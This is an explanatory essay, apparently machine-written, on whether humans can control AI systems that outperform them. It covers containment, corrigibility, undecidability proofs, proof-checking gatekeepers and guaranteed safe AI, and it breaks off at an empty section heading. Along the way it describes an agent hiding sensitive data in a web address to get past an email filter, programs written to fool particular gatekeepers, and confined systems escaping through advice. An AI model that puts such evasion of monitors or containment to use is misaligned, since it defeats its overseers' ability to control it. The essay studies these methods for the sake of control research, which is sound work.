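# Whether humans can control AI systems that outperform them, and why restricted systems can still surprise

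## What it means to control an AI system, and what is in dispute

The AI control problem is how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems under human direction as they come to outperform people. For decades, it mostly concerned a few mathematicians and philosophers. By July 2026, it also concerned employees of the companies that build the most capable systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 of these employees warned that development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

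Two claims are in dispute. Some researchers hold that people cannot keep control of a system that outperforms them. Some also hold that a system can have unforeseen consequences even when it does only the task its makers gave it.

*Control* here means people's ability to set goals for a system or a situation and reliably achieve them, including the ability to correct or stop the system. *Oversight* is one means of control, in which people, or other AI systems that they trust, check what a system does and correct it. *Containment* is another, and it limits what the system can reach or affect, for example by cutting its network access. Older papers call it confinement or boxing. *Alignment* is how well the system's own goals match those of the people who build and use it. People can control a badly aligned system for as long as its containment works. A well-aligned system that nobody could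 stop might do everything people want, but they would not fully control it.

Some AI systems are harder to control than others. *Narrow AI* works in one domain, such as playing Go or setting prices. *Superintelligence* would far exceed the best human minds in practically every field. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees, and most of the argument is about what happens as that gap widens. Few people dispute that the simplest systems can be controlled. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, grants that programmers can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program line by line and control it completely.

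### Early statements of the worry

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of feedback and regulation in machines and living things), explained how people might lose control in a 1960 essay in the journal *Science*. He argued that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not see the danger until it is too late to intervene, so they should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. This can happen even with machines that lack superhuman intelligence, and one of his examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat the man who wrote it.

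In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, doubted that confining such a machine would keep it under control. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and can only give them advice. Over the years, he thought, the prisoner would come up with advice that happened to set it free.

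### Control as setting and reaching goals

Much of the later literature discusses losing control without defining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion", and then to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and someone who buys an honest lottery ticket does not control the draw, even if the ticket wins. Companies, governments and research communities can all be in control in this sense, and so in principle could an AI system that shows enough goal-directed behaviour, whether or not it is conscious.

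Chin and colleagues name four requirements. A delivery company, which they use to explain how the goals of parts and wholes relate, can illustrate all of them:

- The company must be able to set goals and to reset them. When a bridge closes, it has to be able to promise a later delivery.
- It needs a working control loop, a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. A dispatcher sees where the trucks are, picks a new route and gets it to the driver in time.
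- Its range of responses has to match the range of disturbances it meets, a condition that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. Without a spare truck, even an excellent dispatcher cannot make up for a breakdown.
- The goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. If drivers care only about finishing early and leave parcels at the wrong doors, the company has lost control of its deliveries although every truck runs on time.

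Most authors treat loss of control as a failure to constrain an AI system, but Chin and colleagues define it by whether people can still achieve their goals. People can lose control in one sense without losing it in the other. In one of their cases, fake AI-generated submissions swamp research journals. Each program may be doing exactly what its user asked, and each user could switch it off. The editors have still lost some of their ability to pick out good work, although no AI system has gained control of anything. People might also keep the food supply and the courts working by setting constraints and incentives, as governments do with economies, without directly commanding the AI systems that help to run them.

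Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that, as they acknowledge, it has existed for a long time. Their examples include an airline's chatbot that offered discounts against company policy. Because the term covers both that chatbot and the permanent end of human self-government, it will mislead unless the speaker specifies who has lost control and at what level, as they recommend. Some social theorists object more radically that nobody ever commands a complex society from outside, and that people can only "perturb" it and see what happens. Chin and colleagues answer that anyone who perturbs a system and reliably gets the intended result has imperfect but meaningful control. That seems right, but their answer depends on reliability, which is in doubt for systems more capable than their overseers.

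Formal authority is not enough for control either, since someone can approve every decision without being able to judge it. *Meaningful human control* requires that people understand enough, and can intervene effectively enough, for their decisions to determine what happens. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, insists that people must keep ultimate authority over the AI systems they work with, but also lists known effects of automation that undermine this authority: operators lose track of the situation, and their manual skills decline.

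### Four ways to stop a car

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) distinguishes four types of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
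| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it predicts that a workout would do the passenger good |

Further down the table, a badly chosen order is less dangerous, but the passenger also has less say. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can have control or safety but not both, because obedient machines carry out foolish, contradictory or malicious orders, while machines that act on their own better judgment leave people with no control.

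The table, however, does not separate how much the car infers from who has the final say. A car can guess that the passenger wants a rest stop and still pull over when the passenger says, "No, here." Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating its operators. A corrigible version of the aligned car would give the passenger more control, in Chin and colleagues' sense, than a car that follows orders literally and parks in traffic. Whether anyone can build a superhuman system that stays corrigible is a separate and much harder question. People can be dangerous when they give a powerful tool malicious orders, but that is no evidence that the tool is uncontrollable.

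### Limiting a system or shaping its goals

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided proposed methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do. It includes containment, off switches and tripwires (monitors that shut a system down when they detect signs of dangerous activity). Motivation selection shapes the system's goals so that it would do no harm even without those limits.

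Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control can only be a temporary measure against superintelligence, since the restrictions would have to hold against a system better than its builders at finding flaws in them. The computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, whom he quotes, propose controlling the system's motivation instead. They concede that controlling a far more intelligent system that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible, but they argue that the designers decide its goals and that intelligence is no threat in a system that strives only to help. Developers of current systems, however, do not write goals into them as lines of code. They train the systems on data and feedback and then try to find out what the training produced. Motivation selection therefore replaces the problem of containing a system with the problem of knowing what goals it has.

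A *restricted system* is one that its makers deliberately limit, in any of four ways. Restrictions on access keep the system away from networks, files or tools. Restrictions on output fix the form of its answers, for instance to yes or no. Restrictions on task confine it to one job, such as setting prices. Restrictions on training withhold certain data or skills while the system is learning. Each kind removes some of the ways a system could cause harm. Some argue that a restricted system can still cause harm, or at least surprise, through the work it is meant to do.

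A restricted system can surprise its designers in two main ways. In *specification gaming*, it satisfies its literal objective in a way they did not intend. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for each scrap of dirt it collects can empty its own bin on the floor and start again. A *side effect* occurs when pursuing an objective has a consequence that the objective does not mention. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a household robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because nobody told it that the cat has sentimental value. Neither robot has escaped or needs to be smarter than its owner. Restricted systems could therefore still surprise people even if superintelligence never arrives, or if it arrives and is manageable.

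### No guarantee, failure in practice, and giving control away

Writers on superhuman AI often merge three claims that need different evidence.

One disputed claim is that no guarantee of control is possible. A *guarantee* is a proof that a stated kind of harm cannot occur under stated assumptions, which is much stronger than a low estimate of risk. Some arguments for this claim rest on *undecidable* questions, which are yes-or-no questions that no single procedure can answer correctly, in finite time, for every case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has pointed out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. He also distinguishes two uses of the word "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, and concludes that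 people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is 100 per cent safe.

His conclusion depends at least as much on an added premise as on the proofs. The premise is that partial safety does not count as safety when human survival is at stake. Someone willing to take a small risk for large benefits can accept every proof and still reject the conclusion. It also matters that he concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier and average cases to future work.

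A different claim is that control will fail in practice, which is a forecast with a probability attached. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The researcher Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, put the chance of successfully aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 80 per cent, partly because designers have complete freedom over how they build it and need only one approach that works. Neither having a guarantee nor lacking one would settle such forecasts. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will get around to solving it in time.

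*Who Can Say No?* reports that after one AI incident in 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping it offered no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The panel meant that one success proves little, which is easy to mistake for a prediction of failure.

Finally, people may give up control gradually by handing decisions to AI systems one at a time, with no rebellion and perhaps no malfunction. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "loss of control" for both this and cases where AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them, provided there is no clear path to regaining control. Proofs about programs have little bearing on gradual handover, which depends on what people and institutions choose to do.

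None of the three claims is a prediction of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse.

Surveys of researchers provide only loose evidence about the forecast. In October 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they contacted. Roughly a quarter of them estimated the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent. Another 1,321 estimated the probability of the same outcome from future AI advances in general, and their median was 5 per cent. The second median should be at least as high as the first, because failed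 control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause that outcome. Small differences in wording or sample may therefore shift the answers by as much as the answers themselves. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's method, also treats the numbers as rough estimates, but notes that the median for the general question was still 5 per cent among respondents who had given the subject little thought. In the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 per cent named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. The results are compatible, since a person can think a disaster has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of happening and still worry more about harms already under way. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that over half of the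 researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, though people can hold that view for reasons unrelated to control.

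## Proofs that no procedure can recognise every harmful program

The most formal arguments that control cannot be guaranteed come from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all. They start from the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which has nothing to do with AI.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program *halts* if it eventually stops, such as after counting down from ten. A program that keeps adding 1 to a number forever never halts. The halting problem is to work out, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will halt. Running the program answers this if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

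In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose such a procedure, D, existed. Someone could then use it to write a program, G, that takes a program's text as input and asks D whether that program halts when given its own text. G then does the opposite of D's answer, looping for ever if D answers "halts" and stopping if D answers "runs for ever". When G is given its own text, D's answer about G is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare D to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel, which fails when an author looks up her own entry and does the opposite.

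In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program, a question such as whether it will ever print the letter X. His theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of the program's text, such as its length, which anyone can measure.

The proof reduces the halting problem to each such question. Suppose a program Q has the property and a program that does nothing for ever lacks it. (If the idle program has the property, the argument works with the roles swapped.) For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M silently and, if M finishes, behaves exactly like Q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts. A procedure that could tell whether any given program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

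### From halting to harm

Harmlessness looks like a property of this kind, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) base their argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* on that. They imagine experts testing a superintelligence inside perfect containment before deciding whether to let it out, and ask whether any test could guarantee the right decision. They assume, in the experts' favour, that people can write reliable control strategies in a precise programming language. The argument uses three programs. R stands for the AI system's program and D for its input, the state of the world.

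- *Harm(R, D)* returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise.
- *Control(R, D)* applies *Harm* and lets R run only if the answer is "false".
- *HaltHarm(T, I)* runs any chosen program T on an input I, sealed off from the outside world. If T finishes, *HaltHarm* then executes *HarmHumans()*, a set of instructions that harms people.

*HaltHarm* harms people exactly when T halts, so applying *Harm* to *HaltHarm* would show whether T halts. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and every input, which means *Harm* cannot exist. *Control* cannot exist either, because checking whether it lets a program run would show whether that program is harmful.

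The result so far concerns all programs, but an engineer usually wants to know about one. To apply it to a single superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such a system is so complex that it must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can run any program it receives as data. They also assume that the state of the world can contain any such program and that the superintelligence has at least one harmful operation available. Predicting this one system would then be as hard as predicting every program, and they conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

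The assumption that a superintelligence can carry out arbitrary calculations is too weak to support Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion. They also need to assume that it lets those calculations decide whether it harms people. *HaltHarm* is unpredictable because its last line causes harm once an arbitrary calculation ends. But a system could run any program in a sealed part of its memory while the code around it never passes the results to anything that can do harm, and the proof of that might be short.

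Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that programmers handle other undecidable problems by accepting approximate answers. They expect that at best people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful, which is a much weaker claim than the title of their paper makes. They observe that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They doubt that the same confidence is justified for superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle the question.

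### Every program, or this one

Some newspapers reported the result as a proof that safe AI is impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which works on AI safety and had no interest in playing down the danger, objected within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) mainly argues that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Researchers have also proved that a whole operating system meets its specification.

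CSER also rejects the added assumption. Engineers could in principle build an AI system that surpasses people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary subroutines, because those tasks are not arbitrary. As Turing remarked, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty, they say, would need a language that can express any computation, and the state of the world as its input. Their point about the input is serious and is discussed below, but their point about the language is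 weak, since programmers can write the harmless printing program in any such language. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably, but here too, a system that can express an undecidable computation need not perform one.

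None of this makes AI systems easy to predict. CSER says that complex programs can have unintended consequences, and regards this as a great potential source of risk. It disputes only the claim that prediction is impossible in principle.

### What a gatekeeper can confirm

If no procedure can judge every program correctly, it matters which judgments are still possible and what kinds of errors occur. A checker that sometimes rejects a safe program is far less worrying than one that sometimes accepts a dangerous program.

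Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works this out for a setting close to current practice. An AI assistant writes small programs, called plans, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly and can take as long as it needs, but it must back every verdict with a certificate, a piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a plan opens a forbidden safe is the number of steps the plan takes to open it, which anyone can check by running the plan for that many steps.

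| Rule | Can certificates expose every violation? | Can certificates clear every compliant plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the plan received | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |

A finite record can show that a plan opened the safe, but it cannot show that the plan never will, because the next step might open it. For the other two rules, a finite record may not show even a violation. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that has ended early looks the same as one that is slow. A customer who has waited a long time may still get an answer, and one customer's answer does not show that the next customer will get one.

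Pérez-Acle describes a plan, only a few lines long, that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's 1742 conjecture holds that no such number exists, so the plan is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote in November 2026, so no gatekeeper could certify the plan. In his simulations it passed every test up to a million steps. A similar plan, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

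Proving Goldbach's conjecture would not enable the rules to recognise every safe plan. Pérez-Acle shows how to write, for any reliable set of rules, a safe plan that those rules miss. The plan searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Reliable rules can never certify this plan, so it searches for ever and never touches the safe. It is only about as long as the rules. Adding it to the rules as a special case produces a longer set of rules, which misses another safe plan.

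#### Time limits

Real systems do not let programs run for ever, and a time limit removes the undecidability. We can find out whether a plan opens the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in a *sandbox*, a sealed environment where it can do no damage. But no checker can be both right about every plan and much faster than that. Someone can write a plan that runs the checker on the plan's own text and, if the checker finishes early enough in the hour, does the opposite of what it predicted.

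The same reasoning weakens a common objection to these proofs, that real computers have finite memory and so nothing about them is truly undecidable. A computer with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and an always-correct checker may need about that many steps. At 300 bits, that is already more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

#### Refusing what the gate cannot clear

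However, a gatekeeper does not have to judge every plan. Pérez-Acle proves that it can meet all its duties if there is a checkable set A that contains every plan it must admit (the set O) and only permitted plans (the set P), so that O ⊆ A ⊆ P. It may admit or refuse safe plans outside O. Programmers already rely on gates of this sort. The eBPF verifier admits an extension program to the core of an operating system only if it can prove the program safe. With *proof-carrying code*, the program must instead supply a proof that the gate can check.

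The gate can turn away many safe programs. Among tiny model programs with three internal states, the crudest safe list, which admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation, let through 71.9 per cent of the safe ones. With five states, it let through 47.3 per cent. Better lists would admit more. Rule-writers can also help by requiring something visible. For example, a finite record can confirm that a program has followed the rule "publish a signed statement before acting".

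Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at the shortest length and 30.2 per cent of those at the longest. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. But the confidentiality test wrongly refused up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs however long it ran, because the refused programs published the same endless sequence at different speeds.

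The results changed when he wrote plans against particular gatekeepers. He tried eight checking methods at eight time limits, and only the method that ran the plan for the full time was ever right about the plan aimed at it.

Which of these two results matters more for AI depends on who writes the programs. Random programs aren't designed to get past the gate, but a capable system with bad goals might write ones that are, and then a good record on ordinary programs would be poor evidence. However, one of the seven failing methods refused everything, and its mistake was rejecting a plan that would have done nothing once rejected. A gate that admits only programs it can prove safe makes the same harmless kind of mistake, even against an adversary.

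McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, applies a related idea to AI agents, which act through tools such as email and web browsers. He proposes a design in which the agent's code may compute anything but can only request actions, and a single gate carries out or refuses each request. The gate checks whether a particular request has the required permission, which is a finite question, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. McCann, who works for a company in this field, gives the example of an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter. The agent hides sensitive data in a web address and sends it through the browser, which nobody monitors. A single gate would at least receive that request.

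Whether the gate would recognise the hidden data and what happens after it allows an action are separate questions. McCann warns that a system with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully. Pérez-Acle adds a similar caveat that opening the safe is a specified event, which he does not offer as a model of harm.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a program covers only that program, so if an AI system rewrites its own code, people also need to know whether the next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that they cannot know this for any general AI system.

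He treats self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into a successor. The successor's behaviour must depend only on the original's behaviour, not on how the original is written. The rule must also make at least one safe program unsafe, and must not turn the program that does nothing into a safe one. He then considers the property that applying the rule once doesn't change whether a program is safe. Some programs have this property and others lack it, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

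That much is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can receive lasting certification. He calls such systems narrow, whatever range of tasks they can do, and infers that a system cannot be both safe and general. His proof of this step is one sentence long, and it replaces "no procedure works for every program" with "no certificate exists for this program unless it stops changing".

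A small example shows why the step fails. In it, a program is safe if it answers every request. The rule for self-modification depends on the program's answer to request 0. If that answer is even, the successor adds 2 to all the program's answers. If it is odd, or if there is none, the successor never answers anything. This rule makes many safe programs unsafe and meets all the conditions of the theorem, so no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stay safe. But suppose the first program answers 0 to everything. Its successor answers 2, the next one 4, and so on. The system never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that it will always answer, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number.

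Gumbau Mezquita nearly concedes the point when he discusses containment. He writes that the theorem may not apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, although the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The interesting question is how much capacity it would lose, and the theorem does not help answer it. He also accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical matter.

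He also argues against using one AI system to supervise another. A supervisor that can fully audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, he reasons, so it needs a supervisor too, and the chain never ends. This argument holds if the supervisor has to predict everything the other system might do, but not if the supervised system must supply proofs. The program that checks a proof can be small and fixed, and it need not be able to find the proof or rewrite itself.

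His result about testing is harder to get around. For any test that observes a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, someone can construct a system that behaves perfectly on those inputs and badly on others, and that keeps doing so through every revision of itself and of the test. Passing tests, however many, therefore cannot guarantee that a system will behave well on other inputs. The result does not show that such systems are likely, because constructing one requires knowing in advance which inputs the testers will use.

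### Building systems that always halt

If no procedure can verify arbitrary systems, engineers can avoid building them. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a finite set of components proven to have a given property and combining them only through operations proven to preserve it. This allows infinitely many systems, all with that property. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because nobody has to inspect a finished program of unknown origin.

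Melo and colleagues care most about halting. A standard neural network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of simple arithmetic. In principle someone could then check its answer to every possible input, but an input of L bits gives 2 to the power L cases, far too many for any real network. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. They assume that people have a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". If the judge rejects the network's answer, the filter substitutes a dummy answer that the judge is known to accept. The combined system satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network has learned, but it needs extra computing time and gives some useless answers.

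Loops break this guarantee. A language model writes its answer piece by piece until it produces a marker that means "end of text". Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. But an AI agent puts the model inside a larger loop of planning, using tools and looking at the results. That loop may never end either, and a judge that approves single answers does not cover the whole run. Some methods for improving a model's reasoning also deliberately make it run longer, by inserting the word "Wait" when it would otherwise stop reasoning.

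As a remedy, Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest an objective with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter is safer because it stops the system whatever it has learned, while the penalty works only if the system pursues the objective its designers wrote.

A finite number of states can still be too many to check one by one. Melo and colleagues point out that a computer with a megabit of memory has 2 to the power 1,000,000 states, and they would like limits closer to 2 to the power 80. Even 2 to the power 80 cases would take about 38 million years to check at a billion a second. Guaranteed halting makes the safety question answerable in principle, but practical verification still needs shortcuts.

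Gumbau Mezquita objects that proofs about one finite system do not carry over to all finite systems. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. An engineer who certifies one design and forbids unapproved changes does not need such a list. The objection applies only if the system can turn itself into any finite system.

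Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure it, and that the same method could produce a provably misaligned system. They consider writing the judge the main practical difficulty. The judge would have to determine from an answer alone whether that answer is acceptable, but whether a chemical recipe or financial advice does harm depends on what happens after someone uses it.

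### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers have a more ambitious aim, which is to include those consequences in the proof. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable general AI. In Melo and colleagues' summary of their plan, engineers would build AI from components with proven safety properties and run it on hardware that complies with provable contracts. Both men then joined Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which defines a family of such approaches.

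Dalrymple and colleagues start their case from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably has a failure rate below one per million miles, but that estimate may no longer hold once other drivers learn that the car always yields and start cutting in front of it. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to develop as civil engineering did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

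A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain the description is.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a proven limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

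For an AI system that designs medicines, the specification could limit how dangerous a proposed molecule may be, the world model would predict what each molecule does in the body, and the verifier would have to show that the proposals stay below the limit. The verifier can check the proposals without anyone understanding how the AI arrived at them.

Each part already exists for simple settings. Engineers write world models for aircraft controllers and specifications for robots that must not collide with anything. For more complex settings, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models range from an opaque learned simulator, through causal models fully audited by human experts, to models proven consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the gut feeling of human judges to a complete account of everything people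 want. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would amount to a general AI, and probably one that nobody could read. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model instead list a range of things people *might* do, and that the verifier show the system is safe in every case. This approach is sound, but the wider the range, the fewer useful actions will pass. If a system talks to millions of people and any of them might do anything with its advice, the verifier could probably prove very little.

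#### Is the world too complex?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that nobody can model the world accurately enough. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that it goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

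They also reply that an AI system can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if its world can be modelled accurately. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people cannot audit. Their third and strongest reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This defends the method but gives no reason to expect that the assumptions will be true.

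The specification is harder still to write in open-ended settings. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* is harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which is difficult with opaque models.

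*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists guaranteed safety by design among its research priorities, but describes verifiable world models as "challenging to construct". It also discusses extracting what a model has learned and rewriting it as verified code. It gives the example of a physicist who can usually write a program for a method of steering rockets that she has discovered, but cannot write down how she recognises her mother's face. Much of what makes current AI useful may be knowledge that similarly cannot be written down.

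This strengthens the earlier complaint by Alfonseca and colleagues about systems that take the whole state of the world as input. Dalrymple and colleagues would use rigorous models for machinery and looser ones for society. The guarantees would therefore be strongest for questions such as whether a robot arm hits a worker, and weakest for persuasion, politics and markets, where many of the feared losses of control would happen.

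### What cheap proof changes

Dalrymple and colleagues admitted in 2024 that formal proofs were hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and hoped that AI would make them easier. By late 2026 AI had done so. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines of code for the proof-checking program Lean, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the day after the announcement. Garud's *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (2026) reported that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages on paper and that Alpöge does not yet fully understand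 it.

The result is useful for control because people could accept it without following the argument or trusting the system that found it. A gate that demands proofs becomes much more practical if AI systems can write them, and it can also clear more programs. Until that November, nobody could have certified a plan that opens the safe on finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but now they can. The same is true of a plan similar to the Goldbach one. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped in September to prove a weaker version of the conjecture, in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Lean has checked that proof too.

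Turing's theorem applies to AI systems that write proofs, however good they become, because they are programs. For any reliable prover, there are safe plans that it cannot prove safe. In practice, the more pressing problem is that a proven statement may not mean what people think it means.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture. He replaced the requirement that two primes add up exactly to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target equal 0, using subtraction that cannot go below zero. Under that arithmetic 6 minus 20 is 0, so the primes 3 and 3 count as adding up to 20, and to any other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels, the core programs that do the checking, correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written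 is true, although it is not Goldbach's conjecture. The faulty version gave the wrong pair for 999,997 of the 999,998 targets he examined.

Mathematicians can guard against this by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof and uses terms whose meaning they agree on. Safety engineers have good statements for "the arm stays inside this region" and "this program never writes to that file", and proofs of such statements are likely to become common and easy to produce. But for "this system does not harm people", they would need both an agreed definition of harm and a model of how the system's actions lead to it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build from it a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods that already learn world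 models with a measurable error. But a proof checker cannot detect whether the model leaves out something that matters, and nobody yet knows how to write the function *HarmHumans()*, which Alfonseca and colleagues could simply assume.

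## Arguments from the gap in intelligence between controller and system

Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to simple and clever programs alike. Other arguments against control are based on the gap in intelligence: if a system is more intelligent than the people in charge of it, they cannot foresee what it will do or win a contest against it. Some writers present these arguments as proofs, but their strength depends largely on what the writers mean by words such as "predict", "model" and "obey".

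### Predicting a more intelligent system

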